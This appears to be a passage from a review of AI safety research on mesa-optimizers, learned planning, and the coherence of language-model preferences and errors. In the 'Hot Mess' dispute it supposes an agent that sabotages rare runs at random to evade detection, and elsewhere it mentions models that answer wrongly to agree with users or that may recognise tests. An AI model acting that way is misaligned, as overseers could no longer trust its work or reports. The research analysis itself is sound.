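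Coherence alone doesn't make a system dangerous, as Shah's twitching example shows. The danger depends on what the system tends to bring about, how capable it is and whether people can stop it. Developers would need evidence about all three even if they could prove that nothing inside the system computed a maximum.

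## Do trained networks search over options or follow learned rules?

Researchers can't tell from a system's training score how it makes its choices, so they have started to look inside trained networks. They want to know whether a network works out the consequences of its options, like a delivery robot planning a route on a map, or follows learned rules, like a robot repeating a memorized series of turns.

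A chess network might rate a move highly because it has computed the likely replies, or because similar moves have usually been good. Either way, the network scores the legal moves and the program plays the one with the highest score, so the last step is explicit maximization. The two cases differ in whether the scores come from predicting consequences or from learned associations.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The paper uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that is itself an optimizer.

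### When would training favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues expected search to pay when a system faces many different situations. Suppose there are N situations and each needs its own policy. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can supply P bits in total, and the network can supply x bits itself whenever it meets a situation, but building a network that can do this uses up f(x) of the training. Each situation then receives

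(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x².

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

With 10 situations, training can produce a good rule for each, and search adds almost nothing. With 200, the best network relies entirely on its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that a rule learned in one situation is useless in the others, which exaggerates the case for search. It also leaves out errors in the network's predictions, although searching with inaccurate predictions can lead to worse choices than following a simple rule.

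Training tends to favour simple solutions, which can favour search, because a short program that solves any maze can be simpler than a list of every turn in one long maze. Memory also favours search, because it lets a network continue a calculation over several steps. However, a penalty on computing time favours rules worked out in advance. Training might also fail to find a search algorithm, because it improves a network in small steps and half a search algorithm may be useless.

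In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues predicted that mesa-optimizers would appear mainly in more advanced systems, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Researchers used rewards for good results to train a type of network called a DRC, without programming in a search procedure or a model of the game. The network has a memory and runs several rounds of computation before each move.

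In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the network's plans in its memory. The memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the board. A high number on a square in one channel might mean the network will push a box right from that square. The network starts paths at the boxes and at the targets and extends them toward each other. When a path hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so that another path can take over.

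When the researchers repeatedly erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels caused a drop of only 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers made the connections that lengthen paths 1.4 times as strong.

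Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had found such plans in another DRC network using probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so they also changed the plans. In levels with a short and a long route, they altered the network's activity to represent the long one. Making this change in the last layer led the player to walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of the same size. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

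Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist. Their case that the network searches is convincing, but it isn't quite a textbook maximizer. Its training penalized every extra step, yet its path channels don't record how long a path is. It usually takes the shorter path because that one connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. Settling on the first path that connects is closer to satisficing than to comparing every path's total score.

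Sokoban also suits planning unusually well, because every level needs its own solution and the network's grids match the board. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but did not settle whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something very different in four language models completing short sums such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. To find the parts responsible, they replaced one part's activity with its activity during another sum and measured how much the answer changed.

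In Llama3-8B, the model studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of its arithmetic performance. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One, for instance, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers between 130 and 165, and a third those of numbers ending in 8, only 158 would be raised by all three. The model can reach the right answer this way without borrowing or carrying a digit.

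The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to a recognizable pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. The drop was smaller on other sums. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, they found these rules at every stage of training they examined, with no sign that an earlier algorithm had been replaced.

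This is good evidence against a general algorithm for subtraction, but weaker evidence about search, because a general algorithm can work without search, as a pocket calculator's does. It also shows that a preference for simple solutions doesn't guarantee a compact method, since column subtraction is much shorter to describe than hundreds of partial rules. One reason may be that these models process a number such as 226 as a single unit, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process digits separately might work differently. The researchers also chose the categories of rules themselves, so they may have missed structure that people don't easily recognize.

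### Look-ahead and rules in the same chess network

Chess is a useful case because the same network can play with or without a search program. The engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. One part of the network, the policy, suggests moves, and another predicts who will win. Engineers train the policy to predict which moves the search will examine most.

In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network represents future moves even when no search program is running. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced this as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, where the signal was weak. The network also processed alternative lines of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to another. How much it looked ahead depended strongly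 on the kind of position.

However, the network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have played after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles a middle layer had the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The look-ahead still seemed to work in them, and a probe could identify the player's next move after the winning one with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

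The forgotten moves were mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. When they altered the network's activity to make it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the original had solved.

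The preference for safety looks like a heuristic that usually helps but sometimes overrides a correct calculation. Most of the overriding happens in the last layer, which also raises the network's rating from 1670 to 2268. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in a newer Leela network. In one position where White could checkmate immediately, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced this preference to an excessive emphasis on defence. They also found that the network processes candidate moves largely in parallel, unlike a program that searches a tree one branch at a time.

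Improving a chess network's tactics doesn't necessarily make it a stronger player. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a strong Leela network further by having it play against itself without search. This raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% and did not weaken its play. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points, which implies an expected score of about 18% against the original.

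### How much does search add in chess?

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared two ways of choosing a move without a tree search. The program can play the move with the highest policy probability, or it can look one move ahead by having the network evaluate the position after each legal move and playing the move with the best evaluation. Looking ahead takes about 20 times as much computation.

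| Network | Rating, policy's favourite | Rating, one move ahead | Puzzles, policy's favourite | Puzzles, one move ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | 2374 | 2466 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Older Leela network | 2096 | 2168 | 82.1% | 92.5% |

Looking one move ahead added 92 points for the newer network, enough to turn an even match into an expected score of about 63%. But even without looking ahead, the newer network chose much better moves than the older network did when looking ahead. Improving what the network had learned therefore helped more than this small amount of search, and took far less computation per move.

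Full tree search adds more, but it is hard to say how much. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Leela with search at 3444 in April 2026 and Stockfish, a leading engine that relies on search, at 3652. Leela's rating is almost 1,000 points above the best one in the table, but some of that gap could come from differences in opponents. Miłosz and colleagues point out that an earlier chess network was rated 2895 against people online and only 2299 in a tournament of engines.

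The forgotten puzzles allow a more direct comparison of the policy with search. They were selected because the policy got them wrong, but when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, it examined the correct move more often than any other in 99.4% of them. This shows that search can correct a rule that fails in unusual positions, but not how much search helps over a whole game, because these puzzles are not typical positions.

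### Search around a language model

Current AI systems can likewise add search around a language model. A model that subtracts by partial rules can also write out the calculation. For 226 − 68, it can write that 16 − 8 is 8, 11 − 6 is 5, and 1 is left, so the answer is 158. Each step may still rely on learned associations, but together the steps follow a general method that works for much longer numbers. The written text serves as memory, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to make search easier.

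Written reasoning becomes a search when the model tries an approach, finds a problem and goes back. Sandmann and colleagues describe the language model in a reasoning model as guiding a search through possible chains of thought. Developers then train the model on the chains that succeed, much as Leela's policy learns from its tree search. After this training, the model may do by habit some of what it once had to work out in writing. A program can also sample several complete answers and select one, as in best-of-N.

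Agents that work on long tasks can search by acting. A programming agent might write a plan, change some code, run the tests, and undo the change if the tests fail. The whole system then compares alternatives and drops those that don't work, even if the network doesn't look ahead within any single step. Finding only learned rules in the network would therefore be poor evidence that the agent can't plan.

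A written plan isn't proof of planning either. The model might pick its answer by habit and then write reasons for it, or reach the right conclusion in writing and give a different answer. The chess results make the second possibility plausible. Sandmann and colleagues also cite studies in which language models had the correct answer in a middle layer but gave a wrong one, for example to agree with the user. Researchers can test whether a plan matters by changing it and checking whether the agent's actions change too, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

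### Does search imply a single goal?

Hubinger and colleagues worried about search because they expected systems that search to have a coherent objective. In a footnote, they call this an assumption and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. The Sokoban and chess studies don't test this assumption, because each network played only one game. A network that plans how to push boxes might have no goal outside the puzzle.

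A general system could plan well in several areas and still be inconsistent between them. The travel assistant from the previous section could search thousands of flights and taxis and still waste money overall if it valued time differently when choosing flights than when choosing taxis. Rules can also produce consistent behaviour, as when the arithmetic neurons together give the right answer.

Another approach measures goal-directedness from behaviour without identifying the mechanism behind it. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) score a policy by how many times more likely it is to have come from optimizing a randomly chosen reward than from choosing actions at random. If the two origins are equally common and a classifier gives the first an 80% probability, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In artificial environments with ten states, high-scoring policies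 tended to keep moving and to reach more states.

Their test on language models is harder to interpret. They trained copies of a model to predict either every word of a text or only one randomly chosen word, which they treat as similar to frequent and rare rewards. A classifier could distinguish the copies by their internal activity, even on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the form of training affects a model's internal activity, but that could happen in a model without a goal. Testing whether a language model has consistent goals across areas requires comparing its choices in those areas.

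## Do language models become more consistent as they grow more capable?

Researchers can compare a language model's choices across many subjects simply by asking it questions. The answer depends on what they mean by consistency, because a model can pass one of these tests and fail another:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Transitive choices | Does the model avoid choosing A over B, B over C and C over A? |
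| Preferences that generalize | If it chooses A over B, does it still do so after A improves? |
| Preferences that guide action | Does it work differently when the work would bring about an outcome it prefers? |
| Repeatable errors | When it gets a task wrong, does it make the same mistake every time? |

"Preference" here means only a pattern in a model's choices, whatever produces it.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

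Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented two outcomes at a time and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often the model would choose each outcome.

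They then fitted a utility function that treats inconsistent answers as noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4, and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 80% of the time.

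A utility function fitted the choices better in models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test. Choosing at random between each pair of options would make preferences circular in a quarter of all triples (A over B, B over C, but C over A), but in the largest models fewer than 1% were circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average utility of its outcomes, as coherence requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

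These results count against the argument that noise keeps trained systems from becoming coherent. Developers trained the models on text and ratings from people who disagree with one another and never gave them a utility function, but the models' choices still became more consistent as the models scaled up. Some of the resulting preferences were probably unintended. For instance, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

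However, avoiding circles is a fairly easy test. The 500 outcomes form more than 20 million triples, and most of these probably contain outcomes of very different value. A rough ranking is enough to avoid circles among them, so a low rate of circles is weak evidence about choices between outcomes of similar value.

### One ranking or several?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether the remaining inconsistencies are noise around a single ranking. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit.

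Suppose a model has one ranking and the same noise for every item. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, the higher of the two rates. The models violated this condition more than chance would explain in nearly all combinations of model and area, and changes in wording or order did not account for the violations.

This doesn't rule out the utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because those allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. If C's utility is very noisy, a model could almost always choose A over B but choose A over C only 75% of the time. However, no single set of average utilities can produce circular preferences like those of gpt-oss-20b. That model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to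 sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues often predicted the choices better by assuming that a model switches at random between several consistent rankings. As with human choices, such switching can produce circular preferences even though each ranking is consistent. The number of rankings needed to predict a model's choices showed no simple trend with capability. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one in three of the areas but about three for jokes. For the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B, it was about two for the moral dilemmas and one for everything else.

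The researchers suggest that the rankings reflect different value systems in the training data. That is plausible for moral dilemmas, but OLMo 3 7B needed almost five rankings for city populations, which have correct answers. The city rankings may just be different sets of wrong guesses.

### Do the preferences survive small changes?

In *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested whether preferences generalize to slightly different outcomes. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. If the original outcome were the protection of a rainforest, for instance, a worse version might protect it only on paper and a better one might also pay for rangers.

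They kept 100 of these ladders after checking that each step was a real improvement. Each model compared every version with the same 30 unrelated outcomes 20 times, for a total of about 420,000 questions per model. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative. The main score is the share of seven-step sequences in which the model's rate of choosing the ladder outcome never falls.

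| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. The models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome about 97% of the time, but they didn't apply that ranking reliably when they compared each version with something else.

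Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning before answering mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model scored highest both with and without reasoning. GLM-4.5, however, did worse with reasoning. Comparing the GPT models also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which Ajayi and colleagues suggest might make the small models more coherent.

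The score is also very strict. If each of the six steps in a ladder had an independent 8% chance of going the wrong way, only about 61% of sequences would pass. A drop from ten choices in twenty to nine is enough to fail, so some failures could be random variation in the measurements. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, even though it has ignored the improvements. Opus 4.6, which also wrote the ladders, got the highest score, and it may have been helped by how unusually little its choices changed from one version to the next.

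These problems make the exact percentages hard to interpret, but the results still conflict with the earlier picture of steadily growing coherence. The reasoning results suggest that some inconsistency arises while a model is working out its answer, much like late noise in people. But reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, and only from 7% to 10% on those about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data on subjects like religion. If so, conflicting data could limit coherence in a way that more reasoning doesn't fix.

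### Do the preferences guide what models do?

A model could rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with five frontier models and 72 possible donation recipients. Each model's preferences correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with its advice to users about where to donate. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

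The models' preferences affected their work on other tasks much less. Slama and colleagues told each model that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks in which the models acted as agents.

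Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more direct test on seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two texts without seeing the outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, leaving out ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%.

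The judges could detect other differences in quality:

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort shows that the models had room to improve. Preferences still didn't matter in the essay task when the models reasoned before writing or when differences in utility were larger. A small effect remains possible, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost. The models might also have recognized the test and behaved differently. In a discussion of his post *Do LLMs have desires*, Ackerman called this a reasonable concern but doubted that these models were sophisticated enough for it to explain the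 result.

The result is good evidence that a fitted utility function need not describe a model's motives in other situations. It doesn't show that the model has no preferences about outcomes. A professional translator may care which charity gets her fee but translate equally well whichever one it is, and models may behave similarly because developers train them to give every user good work. The harmful outcomes did lower quality, so stated consequences can affect a model's work, although the models may just have been reacting to the kind of request that developers train them to avoid.

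Both June studies included GPT-5.4 Mini. Its choices fitted a utility function with 94.3% accuracy, but without reasoning it passed only 54.1% of the ladder sequences, and its preferences had no reliable effect on its writing. The 94.3% figure alone would therefore overstate how far one set of values governed its behaviour.

Inferring preferences from decisions can work better than asking about them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four model configurations medical cases and asked separately for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then worked out which penalties for each outcome would best explain the decisions. If missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring isn't an option, a model should diagnose the disease whenever its probability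 exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. No set of penalties would explain a model that diagnosed at 30% but not at 60%.

The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with fitted costs, and these costs described the decisions much better than the models' stated preferences did. All the models were also poor at reporting the costs their decisions implied. A system can therefore behave roughly as if it were maximizing within one kind of task, even when its answers about its own goals don't describe its decisions well.

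The gap also appears in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the results of the final round, where there are no later moves to plan for. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the models earned for themselves.

### Do models make the same mistake every time?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied models' errors instead of their preferences. They usually ran a model on the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into squared bias and variance, as in the earlier formula for predictions. Here the variance comes from repeated runs of one trained model, not from training it on new samples. They define

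error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors in every run, and a value of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

If an agent passes a programming test in a share q of its runs, its squared bias on that test is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). These add up to the failure rate, 1 − q. The table applies this to three imaginary agents that repeatedly attempt the same ten tasks, with one test per task.

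| Agent | Failure rate | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tasks and passes the rest | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each task in 80% of runs | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Passes each task in 98% of runs | 2% | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 98% |

For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. The agent that passes 98% of the time is the most reliable, but it also has the highest error-incoherence, because almost none of its few errors are systematic. If an agent used to fail a hard test every time and now passes it half the time, its error-incoherence has risen from 0% to 50%.

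Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Longer runs had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with similar accuracy.

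Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging answers from several runs also helped, because the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs. In the imaginary example, if someone could compare the results, taking the majority result of five runs would raise one agent's success rate from 80% to 94%, but it would not help the agent that always fails the same two tasks. Averaging is also impractical when an agent takes actions that it can't undo.

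The relationship between model size and error-incoherence was mixed. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence when the questions were easy, but the same or slightly higher error-incoherence when they were hardest. The arithmetic above could explain part of the rise, since larger models begin to solve questions that smaller ones always get wrong. In an artificial task, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step toward a minimum. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

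### The dispute over "Hot Mess"

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, the failures will probably not look like the pursuit of a stable goal. RobertM, a blogger, objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence is a share of error and doesn't measure the total amount. A superhuman system with tiny errors could have very high error-incoherence and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. He also argues that in most experiments error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew larger. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

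Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the researchers expect more capable models to become better at pursuing the outcomes they were trained for, and are asking what the remaining failures will look like. He pointed out that incoherence clearly increased with intelligence in two of their three experimental settings. But those two were the artificial optimizer task and a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of humans, animals, organizations and AI models. Results were mixed in the third setting, which tested language models on real questions.

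RobertM also says that the paper assumes away deceptive systems. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true only if the system acts on its goal in most runs. Suppose an agent sabotages one run in a hundred, chosen at random to avoid detection, and does the task correctly in the others. Its error-incoherence would be 99%, the same as that of an honest agent that makes an accidental error in one run in a hundred.

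The critics and the researchers agree on some points. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppy parts of the blog post that accompanied the paper. In another reply, the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers because it has other meanings that they did not study. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence", while the revised paper calls it "error-incoherence".

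The finding about longer reasoning is stronger than the one about size, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could be the cause. A short argument might make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while long arguments could lead to any answer. Longer runs would then give more varied answers even if extra reasoning did not make the model less stable.

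### Absent goals or unreliable pursuit?

A system whose failures vary may still have a goal. An archer whose arrows land on all sides of the bullseye is probably aiming at it with an unsteady hand. Similarly, if an agent usually completes a task and its failures have little in common, the simplest explanation is that it pursues the task unreliably. But an agent that passes a test half the time by luck has the same error-incoherence as a skilled agent that loses track of the task half the time. Researchers have to look at what happens during the runs to tell them apart.

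*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs in 11 families of frontier models. Successful runs tended to use tools in similar ways, even across models. On tasks that a model sometimes solved, failed runs drifted from this pattern gradually rather than after a single early mistake. On tasks that a model never solved, it took the wrong path more consistently. These results support unreliable pursuit of a goal as an explanation for many variable failures, although a learned routine could drift in the same way without any goal.

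Agents often fail at tasks they are able to complete. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 programming scenarios. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Zhou and Ackerman had predicted the same model's choices between outcomes with 93.8% accuracy, so a model's stated preferences can be predictable even when its task performance is inconsistent.

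The argument from noise depends on variable behaviour being evidence against a single underlying goal, and these results don't show that it is. Noise that builds up over a long task can stop a system from reaching its goal without changing the goal. This loss of effectiveness matters for safety, but a system that keeps its goal could become more dangerous as its developers make it more reliable.

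*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to separate the causes of an agent's failures. Researchers could take a run in which an agent did something harmful and repeat the relevant instructions just before the decision. If the agent then behaved well, it had probably lost track of the instructions. If the agent still did harm, they could let it ask for more information, in case it had missed a danger it could have discovered. Failures that persisted after both changes would be better evidence of a fault in the agent's values. The post predicts that most failures would disappear, but it reports no experiment.
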